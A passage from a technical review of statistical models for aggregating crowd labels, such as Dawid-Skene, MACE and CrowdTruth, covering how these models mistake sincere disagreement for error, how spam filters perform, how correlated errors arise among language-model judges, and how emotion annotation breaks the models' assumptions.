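A worker who has labelled three items provides almost no evidence about their own error rates. Hierarchical models fill the gap with information about the other annotators. In the version that Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, tested, each entry in a confusion matrix starts as a draw from a bell curve for the whole crowd:

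*b*<sub>jkl</sub> ~ Normal(*m*<sub>kl</sub>, *s*<sub>kl</sub>)

θ<sub>j</sub>(*l* | *k*) = exp(*b*<sub>jkl</sub>) / Σ<sub>r</sub> exp(*b*<sub>jkr</sub>)

The second line turns the draws into probabilities that add up to 1. The model estimates the crowd's average *m* and spread *s* from the data, whereas Pullin and colleagues used fixed priors for the anaesthetists. It pulls each annotator's estimates strongly toward the average when annotators vary little, and only slightly when they vary a lot.

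Suppose the crowd is 80% accurate and the pull toward its average counts as ten answers. An annotator who got one of three items right then gets an estimated accuracy of (8 + 1)/(10 + 3), or 69%, instead of 33%. A few unlucky answers therefore lower a newcomer's estimate less. But the method assumes that newcomers resemble the rest of the crowd, and it still judges them against a single correct answer for each item.

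### Ordered scales

Dawid-Skene treats the points on a rating scale as unrelated categories, so it doesn't assume that annotators are more likely to confuse a 1 with a 2 than with a 5. Raykar and colleagues turn a five-point rating into four yes-or-no questions about whether it is above 1, above 2, above 3 and above 4. They apply the binary model to each question and subtract neighbouring probabilities to find the probability of each rating. Because the four questions are modelled separately, the results can conflict. For example, "above 3" can come out more likely than "above 2".

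For continuous scores, they assume that each annotator reports the true value plus random noise. The consensus is a weighted average in which steadier annotators count for more:

consensus for item *i* = Σ<sub>j</sub> λ<sub>j</sub>*y*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> λ<sub>j</sub>

The weight λ<sub>j</sub> is 1 divided by annotator *j*'s average squared distance from the consensus. If one annotator scores a headline 30 for anger and another scores it 80, equal weights give 55. If the first annotator has four times the weight of the second, the result is 40. An annotator who consistently gives higher anger scores than everyone else gets a low weight, just as a careless one does.

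Some differences between ratings come from how people use the scale. In *Annotation models for crowdsourced ordinal data*, Raykar and Yu give each annotator a private impression of the item and personal cut-points that turn it into a rating, so two people can have the same impression and report different numbers. But the true label in their model is binary, so a headline is either surprising or not. On the surprise ratings from Snow and colleagues' headlines, the model may have ranked the headlines better, since AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.76, but the confidence intervals were wide and overlapping. Accuracy fell from 88% to 86%.

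*AGORA* (2026) analyses language models that rate the quality of outputs. If quality is continuous, Dawid-Skene has a loss that doesn't shrink as the number of items grows, because it treats each rating as a separate class.

### The 2018 comparison

In 2018, Paun and colleagues compared six models on four datasets. Three came from the Mechanical Turk tasks that Hovy and colleagues had used. The fourth came from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players judge, for example, whether a phrase refers to something new or something already mentioned in the text. That dataset had 43,161 labels from 294 players, half of whom had labelled 13 items or fewer.

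All the methods did about equally well on two of the Mechanical Turk tasks. The table gives their accuracy on the other two datasets, measured against expert labels:

| Method | Sentence pairs | Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| One confusion matrix for everyone | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Item difficulty, no annotator differences | 0.89 | not run |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.92 | 0.94 |
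| MACE | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Hierarchical Dawid-Skene | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Hierarchical, with item difficulty | 0.93 | not run |

Modelling differences between annotators helped. Adding item difficulty did not improve accuracy on the sentence pairs, although it had helped in GLAD's simulation. The Phrase Detectives data were too sparse to estimate item difficulty.

The hierarchical model did badly on Phrase Detectives because the players formed two groups, and a single bell curve describes neither well. A handful of skilled players supplied most of the labels, and many weaker ones supplied the rest. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, describe other models that sort workers into clusters with similar confusion matrices, which might suit such a crowd better. These models still assume that the correct answers are the same for every cluster, and only the error patterns differ.

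Since experts disagree too, Paun and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted annotations they had held back, which requires no answer key. Dawid-Skene did worst on the small word-sense dataset because it had too many values to estimate, and the hierarchical versions did best on two of the three Mechanical Turk tasks. This is a useful check on fit, but a model can predict answers well and still treat the less common ones as errors.

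The advantage of reliability models over majority vote also depends on the data. Li and colleagues tested methods on ten datasets, many with five or more labels per item from mostly good workers. In these conditions, majority vote beat most of the more elaborate models. Reliability models are most useful when labels are few or workers are poor.

### Language models as annotators

Researchers now use the same methods to combine labels from AI systems. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) applies Dawid-Skene to four AI readers of administrative text and assumes that their errors are independent. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* combines labels from only two language models. That is too few to determine their error rates from their answers alone, but the study also uses hand-labelled comments as a guide.

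Similar models make similar mistakes, which can badly distort Dawid-Skene's estimates. Suppose three copies of a model always give the same answer and are right on 80% of clips. If all three label a clip "amused", the chance that they are right is still 80%, but treating them as independent gives 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98%.

The estimated error rates can be even more misleading. Suppose two more people label the clips, each right 90% of the time and erring independently. Because the copies never disagree, the best-fitting solution treats their answer as the truth and gives them perfect accuracy. The two people match the copies on only 74% of clips, so the model ranks them lowest even though they are the most accurate annotators.

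Real language models are not identical copies, but they are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

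effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, while independent voters with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%. Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with access to the correct answers. On a test of preferences between pairs of AI outputs, the nine models were again worth only two independent votes.

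Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. If 52 people choose one answer and 48 choose another, and nine models all choose the second, their answers count as nine correlated errors. Kohli's adjustment for difficulty accounts for how much people disagreed, but not for whether the models shared a particular minority reading.

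Shared mistakes also appear where the answers are less open to dispute. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

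Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models with no publicly stated connection that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so a panel of better models may make less independent errors.

One response is to model the dependence directly. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, replace the product of separate probabilities with

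P(votes | label *y*) ∝ exp(Σ<sub>j</sub> *h*<sub>j</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>j<k</sub> *W*<sub>jk</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub>*v*<sub>k</sub>)

Each vote *v* is 0 or 1. The term *h*<sub>j</sub> measures how readily judge *j* votes 1, and *W*<sub>jk</sub> measures how much judges *j* and *k* tend to vote 1 together. Both can depend on *y*. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that ignoring dependence between judges can leave a substantial error rate no matter how many judges vote, even if each is better than chance. Their method outperformed the classical ones on judgements of relevance, toxicity and summaries. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) pursues a similar aim by counting a group of dependent models as roughly one vote.

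These corrections can reduce false confidence, but they can't recover an answer that none of the models gave. In Kohli's test, all nine models missed the human majority's answer on 51 items, so no weighted vote could have chosen it. The corrected reliability models also still assume one true label per item, even for toxicity, where people may apply different standards.

Language models add another difficulty because their answers depend on the prompt. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that choices such as the wording of the prompt and the model used could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. A confusion matrix estimated under one prompt may therefore not describe the same model under another. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using language models as annotators where disagreement between human experts is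 meaningful and not just noise.

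## Can the model tell a mistake from a difference of opinion?

Dawid-Skene can't separate a mistake from a difference of opinion, because it counts both as departures from the latent label. Suppose ten annotators label the same clips "funny" or "not funny". They all pay attention, understand the task and make no mistakes. They agree on 70% of the clips, and on the other 30%, two of them sincerely disagree with the other eight. The majority finds half of the clips funny, both overall and among the contested ones.

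EM starts from vote shares, so each contested clip begins with a probability of 0.8 for the majority's label. The first M-step therefore gives the eight majority annotators an accuracy of 94% and the other two 76%. The next E-step multiplies the evidence on a contested clip:

(0.94/0.06)<sup>8</sup> × (0.24/0.76)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 360 million

Those are the odds in favour of the majority's label. After one more round, the accuracy estimates settle at 100% for the majority annotators and 70% for the minority, even though the minority made no mistakes.

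### Two annotators with the same score

An eleventh annotator might share the majority's sense of humour but watch only 40% of the clips and flip a coin for the rest. This person would give the majority's answer on 40% + 30% = 70% of clips, spread evenly over the two labels, and so would have the same confusion matrix as a careful minority annotator. MACE, the model designed to find spammers, would give both of them a trustworthiness of 0.4.

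The same tie arises for any annotator who does better than chance on a yes-or-no task. Suppose the annotator says "yes" to a share *s* of the items whose latent label is "yes" and "no" to a share *t* of the others, where *s* + *t* is more than 1. An inattentive annotator can produce the same two rates by answering properly on a share *s* + *t* − 1 of the items and otherwise saying "yes" with probability (1 − *t*)/(2 − *s* − *t*). Better-than-chance error rates on such a task therefore never show that an annotator was paying attention. For example, someone with a low threshold for offence might flag everything the majority flags and also 20% of what the majority accepts. Someone who clicks "offensive" without reading on one item in five, and otherwise agrees with the majority, has the same matrix.

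With more labels, an annotator's confusion matrix can sometimes rule out spam. Random clicking is unlikely to explain a person who calls every embarrassed face "amused" and gets everything else right. But that pattern fits equally well whether the person misread the guidelines or sees those faces differently.

Careful minority annotators differ from coin-flippers in how often they agree with each other. The two minority annotators agree on every clip. Two coin-flippers would agree on only 58%, since both would match the majority on 49% of clips and both would differ from it on 9%. Dawid-Skene predicts 58% for either pair because it assumes that annotators' labels are independent given the true label, so it has no parameter for two people who disagree with the majority on the same clips.

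An analyst could compare the predicted agreement with the actual agreement and find that the model fits badly. This check is worth doing, but it wouldn't identify the cause. Two annotators who copied from each other, or who misread the instructions in the same way, would also agree far more than the model predicts. Having annotators label the same items again would at least expose anyone who labels at random.

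A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which items an annotator disagrees with the consensus on. The minority annotators match the majority on all of the uncontested clips and none of the contested ones, but Dawid-Skene estimates their accuracy as 70% on every clip. This averaging causes problems even when every item has a true answer. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes two groups of workers, each expert on one type of item and ignorant about the other, and finds that majority vote does better than Dawid-Skene in this case.

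In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated a crowd much like the invented one, with spam added. They put 80% of 150 annotators in a majority and 20% in a minority, gave them 500 two-label items, and kept five answers per item. They then varied the share of contested items from none to all, and the average spam rate from 0 to 25%. As the share of contested items grew, majority vote, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two related models still recovered the majority's labels but got more of the minority's labels wrong.

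MACE's estimates of the annotators' competence were also worse. They had an average correlation of 0.58 with the rates at which the simulated annotators answered in good faith, compared with 0.81 for the model that Ivey and colleagues propose, which gives each group its own truth. They warn that someone using the older models could mistake good annotators who systematically disagree for poor ones. The correlations were about the same within the majority and the minority, but that doesn't rule out bias against one group, because a correlation stays the same if a model marks everyone in the group down by an equal amount.

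### A posterior is not a share of opinion

One might hope that the posterior at least preserves the disagreement, so that a clip with an 0.84 probability of being funny is one that about 84% of people find funny. It isn't. Suppose that all annotators are 70% accurate and that the two labels are equally common. Each vote for "funny" multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, and each vote against divides them by the same number, so only the margin counts:

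odds of "funny" = (7/3)<sup>votes for − votes against</sup>

A 6–4 split has a margin of two, which gives odds of 5.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.84. A 51–49 split has the same margin and so the same probability, although opinion is almost evenly divided. A 60–40 split gives odds of about 23 million to 1, although the share of people who find the clip funny is 60%, as in the 6–4 case. If everyone's accuracy is cut to 60%, the odds for the 60–40 split are still about 3,300 to 1.

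This certainty is justified if the votes are independent readings of a single fact. A hundred X-ray readers who are each right 70% of the time will almost never split 60–40 in favour of the wrong answer. If the votes are opinions, a larger sample should make the estimate of the 60% more precise, not move it toward 100%.

The model does imply how opinion is divided, but only crudely. Once a clip's latent label is practically certain, the model predicts that 70% of further annotators will choose it. The prediction is the same for every clip with that label, whether the votes so far were split 60–40 or 95–5.

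### Dawid-Skene on chatbot safety ratings

Kohli (2026) measured how much posteriors differ from vote shares on real ratings, as a side test in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, a paper mainly about how many annotators a dataset needs. The ratings came from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which contains conversations where people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Raters judged the last reply in each conversation. In DICES-350, one part of the dataset, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. DICES-990 has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India.

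Each DICES-350 rater answered 16 safety questions about a conversation, covering matters such as harmful content, bias, misinformation and the promotion of brands. The overall rating is unsafe if any answer is "yes" and safe if all are "no". Under this rule, a rater who wrongly clicks "yes" on 2% of questions, at random, would rate 28% of harmless conversations unsafe and would appear to have a markedly stricter view of safety.

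Kohli drew 3, 5, 10 or 20 ratings per conversation and fitted Dawid-Skene to them, then compared both the posteriors and the small sample's own vote shares with the vote shares of all the raters. Kohli ran this procedure five times with different random draws. Dawid-Skene's posterior for one label or the other exceeded 0.99 on 92% of conversations in DICES-990 and 98% in DICES-350.

The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the full vote shares, a measure that is 0 for a perfect match and has a fixed upper limit:

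| Ratings per conversation | DICES-990, vote shares | DICES-990, Dawid-Skene | DICES-350, vote shares | DICES-350, Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.055 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.081 | 0.032 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.093 | 0.014 | 0.107 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.099 | 0.006 | 0.106 |

With more ratings, the sample's vote shares get steadily closer to the full ones, but Dawid-Skene's estimates hardly improve on DICES-350 and get worse on DICES-990. The gap is wider when measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises near-zero probabilities for answers that people did give. With ten ratings per conversation on DICES-350, the divergence was 0.32 for vote shares and 4.29 for Dawid-Skene. Dawid-Skene was also much worse at showing which conversations people disagreed about. With 20 ratings on DICES-350, the correlation between estimated and actual disagreement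 was 0.27 for Dawid-Skene and 0.79 for vote shares.

Vote shares had a built-in advantage here, because the reference consisted of vote shares and included the sampled ratings. On DICES-990, 20 ratings are more than a quarter of a conversation's ratings. Some of the certainty at the smallest sample sizes probably comes from the zeros that affected the anaesthetists' grades. With three ratings per conversation, each DICES-350 rater has only eight or nine ratings, so many confusion matrices will contain a zero unless the analyst uses a prior. Neither point explains why Dawid-Skene failed to improve with 20 ratings. The main cause there is presumably that the model multiplies votes.

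The model accounted for the disagreement by estimating that raters recognise unsafe conversations 78% to 83% of the time but safe ones only 50% to 61% of the time, which is close to chance. Kohli concludes that the model treats legitimate disagreement as incompetence. Put differently, the model sorted the conversations into two groups, one in which about 55% of raters say "safe" and another in which about 20% do, and labelled the first group "safe". At those rates, and if the two groups are equally common, the odds are 78 to 1 that a conversation on which 20 raters split evenly is "safe", because an even split is typical of that group and rare in the other. The label doesn't show that nearly half the raters called such conversations unsafe.

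These rates are hard to reconcile with the published totals for DICES-350. Aroyo and colleagues report that just over 60% of ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure, so about 65% of the definite answers were "safe". In a fitted Dawid-Skene model, the overall share of "safe" answers should lie between the rate for safe conversations and the rate for unsafe ones, but neither rate here is above 61%. The gap could come from the extra raters in Kohli's data, from averaging over people with few ratings, or from the two labels being swapped in the analysis. If the labels were swapped, the near-chance rate belongs to "unsafe" answers, but the posteriors would be just as extreme.

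### Spam in the reference

The full vote shares for DICES-350 include raters suspected of spam. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 people and flagged 19 for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Their analysis uses the remaining 104, but the released data contain all 123, and Kohli reports 123 raters. Kohli also reports 172 raters for DICES-990, which is too many for the 13 people flagged there to have been removed.

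Up to 15% of the votes in the DICES-350 reference may therefore be worthless. If the 104 unflagged raters split 60–40 on a conversation and all 19 flagged raters gave the same answer, the 60% would become 51% or 66%. That is a sizeable error for measuring what people think, but it is small compared with the gap between 60% and a posterior above 99%, so spam can't explain most of the divergence.

Kohli notes that the comparison shows that Dawid-Skene's output differs from the raw vote shares, "not that raw counts are objectively correct". Anyone who believes that each conversation really is safe or unsafe could object that the test penalises the model for estimating the true label instead of reproducing the votes. Kohli adds that this was the simplest version of the model, and that tasks with more than two labels might give it more information.

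Expert labels don't settle whether a rater made a mistake or held a different opinion. A trust and safety specialist rated each DICES-350 conversation and five others checked the rating. These labels differ from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations, and in most of these the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". The experts write the rating guidelines, so they are a good authority on whether a reply breaks company policy, but the crowd might be right about whether ordinary users would regard it as unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and bad items.

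### Removing the annotators who disagree

Reliability scores do more damage when researchers use them to decide whose labels to delete. In the invented crowd of ten, a rule that drops everyone below 75% accuracy would remove both minority annotators. Agreement between two randomly chosen annotators would then rise from about 90% to 100%, which researchers would usually report as an improvement in quality.

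CrowdTruth is a scoring method designed to avoid blaming workers for hard or ambiguous items. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, set out its current form. It represents each worker's answer to an item as a list of 0s and 1s, one for each possible label, and measures how similar two workers' lists are. A worker's quality is then

quality = (average agreement with each other worker) × (agreement with everyone else's combined answers)

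Both parts of a worker's quality score give less weight to items on which workers disagree, and the average over other workers also gives less weight to low-quality workers. An item's clarity is in turn the average agreement between the workers who labelled it, weighted by their quality. The program sets every score to 1 and recalculates the scores until they stop changing. For each label on each item, it reports the share of workers who chose that label, weighted by their quality, so it doesn't have to choose a single true label.

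This helps with the invented example. In a large crowd with the same 80–20 division, CrowdTruth's formulas give the majority annotators a quality of about 0.96, a careful minority annotator 0.64 and the coin-flipper 0.49. The coin-flipper scores lowest because they often disagree with everyone on clips that are otherwise unanimous. But a member of the majority who guesses on about 38% of clips would also score 0.64, so the careful minority annotator is still tied with a careless one. Dumitrache and colleagues suggest that agreement between workers can reveal "communities of thought". An analyst would need the full table of who agrees with whom to see one, because the average agreement used in the quality score is low for any small group, however much its members agree with each other.

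Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how such filters perform on data with known spammers. One dataset was DICES-350, with its 19 flagged raters. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, who answered 16 questions about their experience of the job on a seven-point scale. Data-quality checks had marked 40 of them as spammers. The researchers scored everyone with MACE, CrowdTruth, average agreement or random numbers, then removed progressively more of the lowest scorers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two people agree with how often they would agree by chance.

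Removing nobody treats everyone as genuine, which is correct for 85% of the DICES raters and 81% of the survey workers. Removing a spammer raises this baseline accuracy by as much as removing a genuine annotator lowers it. On the survey, no method exceeded the baseline, so at every cut-off the filters had removed at least as many genuine workers as spammers. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa exceeded the baseline as long as they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and they did best at 2% to 4%, or roughly two to five people. CrowdTruth soon fell below the baseline, as random removal did.

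Fleisig and colleagues also compared the average label on each item after filtering with the average among the genuine annotators. Once more than about 5% of annotators were removed, every method moved the two averages further apart. CrowdTruth did so fastest on DICES-350, and it reduced the variety of answers most on both datasets. The growing distance from the genuine annotators' averages indicates that the filters were removing opinions rather than random clicking. Staying below 5% means removing at most six of the DICES raters and ten of the survey workers, which leaves at least 13 and 30 spammers in the data, respectively.

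### Spammers who agree too much

Most of the spammers in these datasets gave answers whose scores and variety were similar to those of other annotators. A minority stood out, most clearly in DICES-350, because their answers varied unusually little. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that on subjective tasks, identifiable spammers tend to be less random than genuine annotators, whereas many filters are built on the assumption that spammers are more random.

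On DICES-350 this finding is partly circular. Aroyo and colleagues flagged raters for, among other things, giving every conversation the same label, so some of the known spammers had to be repetitive. Someone who clicked at random, but slowly enough, might have escaped notice. The result still matters in practice because repetitive spam is common enough to need a filter and some filters miss it.

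Fleisig and colleagues then added artificial spammers, who were unambiguously unreliable. All three methods were reasonably good at finding spammers who answered at random, but CrowdTruth and kappa performed worse than removing nobody when the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer. If 80% of the majority's answers in the invented crowd were "not funny", a person who always clicked "not funny" would match the majority on 80% of clips. The careful minority annotator matches it on only 70%, so a filter based on simple agreement would remove the careful annotator instead of the spammer.

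Kappa's failure is more surprising, because an annotator who always gives the same answer has a kappa of exactly 0 with anyone whose answers vary, and so should rank near the bottom. But when two annotators both give the same single answer every time, their kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero). The poor result may partly reflect how the software scored those pairs.

MACE found every repetitive spammer that the researchers added to DICES-350, because its model of spam allows for someone who always gives the same answer. It failed completely on the survey. Most of the survey's questions had the same most common answer, with other answers spread around it in a bell shape. MACE treated that answer as correct, so spammers who always gave it appeared perfectly competent, and workers who reported a different experience of their own job appeared unreliable.

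Two datasets are a narrow basis for general rules such as the 5% limit. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 and found only these two usable, because most had no record of who the spammers were or no longer had the spammers' answers. Even in these two, other researchers judged who was spamming, and some of their judgements may be wrong.

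## Which of the model's assumptions do emotion ratings break?

Emotion ratings can break all six of Dawid-Skene's assumptions, but which ones fail in a given dataset depends on what the annotators are rating. Suppose again that a man in a clip laughs after dropping a tray of glasses. He may feel humiliated, his laugh may convey amusement, and the annotator watching him may feel pity. Annotators told only to label "the emotion in this clip" could give all three answers without making a mistake.

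What the man felt is a fact about him, so the truth is the same for every annotator, although it may be a mixture of feelings. But annotators can't observe his feelings and have to infer them from his face, voice and words, any of which he may be controlling.

What a person's laugh conveys depends on how people usually interpret such a laugh. Annotators can see and hear it, and they know the convention for interpreting it if they belong to the community that uses that convention. All annotators share one correct answer only to the extent that the convention is settled, and two communities may interpret the same laugh differently.

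Only the annotator can observe their own emotional response, and other people may respond differently, so ten annotators can give ten different answers and all be right.

*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) points out that a sentence can name an emotion, imply a character's emotional state, move the reader, or gain emotional weight only from its place in the story. It says that guidelines rarely specify which of these annotators should label.

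### How well observers' ratings match self-reports

If the target is what someone felt, their own report is usually the best evidence, though people can misremember or misdescribe their feelings. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, compared speakers' reports with observers' ratings using the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the CCC also falls when one set runs higher or is more spread out than the other.

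In MuSE, a collection of 273 unscripted monologues, speakers rated their own valence and activation (another name for arousal) straight after speaking. Their agreement with observers was 0.299 for valence and −0.039 for activation, so the observers' ratings did not predict how activated the speakers felt. Timing could explain some of this disagreement, because speakers gave one rating for a monologue of about two minutes and observers rated segments of about 12 seconds. Averaging the observers' ratings over each monologue raised agreement on valence to 0.350 but lowered agreement on activation to −0.179.

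Agreement between speakers and observers was much higher in IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, at 0.781 for valence and 0.561 for activation. But these speakers rated themselves after watching their recordings, so they had seen the same evidence as the observers and may partly have been judging their own performance.

AI systems trained on observers' ratings reproduce the gap between those ratings and speakers' own. A speech model that El-Tawil and colleagues trained on observers' ratings of podcasts matched observers' activation ratings in MuSE with a CCC of 0.48, but matched speakers' own ratings with a CCC of 0.03. Valence was easier to predict when people talked about things that mattered to them. A language model's predictions matched speakers' own valence ratings at about 0.8 on the monologues with the highest estimated personal significance, and at nearly zero on those with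 the lowest. But the same model had estimated the significance, so it may have picked out monologues whose valence was easy for it to predict.

Third-party labels of written text also often differ from the writer's own. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 social media users supplied 729 of their own posts and labelled them from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Cohen's kappa between the writer's labels and the annotators' majority vote ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race found 29% of the emotions that writers had chosen, averaged across emotions, compared with 24% for annotators who differed on at least two of these characteristics. The study asked writers to select the emotions "expressed in the post", so their labels may describe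 what they meant to convey and not everything they felt. Annotators' agreement with what the writers felt could be lower still.

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared labels that participants in customer-service chats gave themselves with labels from outside annotators. Average agreement was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one common mismatch, participants reported annoyance and annotators chose neutral.

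Hidden or faked feelings can mislead all the annotators at once. Suppose that in 30% of clips, an annoyed person looks calm or a calm person looks annoyed. Ten annotators each read the face correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Dawid-Skene will recover what the faces show almost perfectly, estimate everyone's accuracy at about 90%, and give most labels a posterior near 100%. But the labels will match the feelings in only 70% of clips, and each annotator's real accuracy about feelings is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. Adding annotators would make the labels match the faces more closely, but not the feelings. No model can correct this from the ratings alone, because they contain no information about which people hid or faked their feelings. The labels are still accurate if the analyst only wants to know what the faces show.

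### Two people's anger

Even when everyone is rating what a text conveys, the shared-truth assumption can fail because annotators use the emotion labels differently. Öhman and colleagues studied how three research assistants labelled 1,677 short passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, choosing up to three of eight emotions for each passage. One assistant never labelled a passage both angry and joyful, while another combined these labels 31% more often than one would expect from how often that assistant used each.

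This pattern could reflect different readings of the passages, different ideas of what "anger" covers, or different thresholds for adding a second label. Öhman and colleagues conclude that the final labels can't be used to separate a person's interpretation of the passage from their interpretation of the task.

They found similar habits in GoEmotions, a set of online comments labelled by 82 raters. Some raters tended to use "anger" and "annoyance" together, and others kept them apart, even after allowing for how many labels each person used overall. The same rater might merge one pair of neighbouring emotions and separate another. If most of a panel puts the boundary between anger and annoyance in the same place, Dawid-Skene will treat that boundary as correct and score raters who put it elsewhere as inaccurate.

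### Mixed emotions

Dawid-Skene also assumes that each item has exactly one label. When the two Hemingway annotators who labelled most of the book named any emotion, one added a second emotion 79% of the time and the other 88%. They entered the same first emotion for 42% of passages, but had at least one emotion in common for 62%. Comparing only the first labels would therefore show disagreement on 58% of passages, but in about a third of these, both annotators named the same emotion somewhere in their answers.

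Suppose a passage conveys both anger and disgust. When annotators have to choose one, 60% choose anger and 40% choose disgust, though all of them would accept either answer. With enough annotators, Dawid-Skene will tend to label every such passage "anger" with near certainty and treat the disgust answers as errors. Disgust then seems much rarer than it is, and the annotators who favoured it seem less reliable.

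Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion, and fitting a separate model to each emotion's answers, fixes this case but not every pair of emotions. When one annotator chose fear for a Hemingway passage, the other was 52% more likely than usual to choose anticipation. But each annotator used fear and anticipation together less often than chance would predict. The annotators apparently regarded the two emotions as rival readings rather than a mixture, so they would still disagree about both if asked separate questions.

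### Annotators with a common outlook

The assumption of conditional independence fails when annotators share a background that affects their answers. In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) had 20 psychology students rate 10,000 Polish political texts, with five students per text. The students were to rate the emotion they read in the text, not their own reaction. The researchers then trained a model on these ratings and gave it only the names of 24 politicians.

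Names from Civic Coalition, an opposition group, scored about 6 points higher for valence on a 100-point scale than names from the governing coalition. When the researchers removed the 459 texts that mentioned these politicians and retrained the model, the gap fell to about 1.6 points. They think the most likely explanation is that annotators let their own political views influence their ratings without realising it.

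The evidence for that explanation is incomplete. Removing the texts also removed whatever emotion they really conveyed, and the check for differences between the texts relied on the same annotators' ratings. Fifteen of the annotators answered a two-question survey, and their answers showed strong support for gay rights, yet the model also scored the most conservative opposition party above the government. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have shared a dislike of the government more than an ideology, and say that the link with the annotators' politics is not definitive.

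If the explanation is right, adding more students from the same department would raise the probability that Dawid-Skene assigns to the biased labels. A government supporter who joined the panel would repeatedly disagree with the others on the same texts and receive a low reliability score. A richer model could allow for correlated answers, but an analyst still couldn't tell from the ratings whether the students or the newcomer had read the texts correctly. The analyst could recruit annotators with a wider range of views, though Plisiecki and colleagues warn that nobody knows which differences matter and that balancing many of them would require a very large team.

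### Faint emotions and personal thresholds

Dawid-Skene assumes that an annotator is as likely to recognise anger in a mild complaint as in a furious rant. But people need different amounts of evidence before they call a text angry. Suppose that half of all angry texts are mild and that one annotator recognises every furious text but no mild ones. The model estimates that this person detects 50% of angry texts. It then treats their "not angry" label as equally informative for every text, although they give that label to all of the mild angry texts and none of the furious ones.

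In the BRIGHTER dataset, people rated six emotions from 0 to 3 in each of 5,655 English texts. Öhman and colleagues used these ratings to separate disagreement about whether an emotion was present from disagreement about its strength. They measured disagreement about presence by entropy, which is 0 when everyone agrees and highest at an even split. Entropy averaged 0.222 for anger and 0.457 for fear or anxiety. Among people who did see the emotion, disagreement about strength varied much less between emotions, from 0.166 to 0.217 on a different measure. A single error rate mixes the two kinds of disagreement, but models that include an item's intensity and each annotator's threshold can separate them.

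On numerical scales, people also differ in how high they score and how much of the range they use. *AVEC 2016* (Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues, 2016) describes recordings of French-speaking people working together over video calls. Six assistants rated valence and arousal continuously. Normalising their scores raised the average CCC between two raters from 0.370 to 0.478 for valence and from 0.277 to 0.431 for arousal.

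Some of the original disagreement therefore came from scale use, but much of it remained after the adjustment. The adjustment also assumes that the raters were scoring the same thing. If one person's scores for a video consistently run ten points above everyone else's, that person may be using the scale differently or, if the task is to report one's own response, may feel more. A model of personal scale use will remove the difference in both cases.

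### Annotators who change

The assumption of stable annotators is doubtful in any long task. Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing Your Annotator*, had people watch 30 one-minute videos of computer games and rate how engaging they were. They shuffled the videos for each person to limit the effects of habituation. The same video could therefore come early for one rater, who might still be learning the task, and late for another, who might be tired. Dawid-Skene doesn't account for learning or fatigue, because it gives each person one set of error rates for the whole task.

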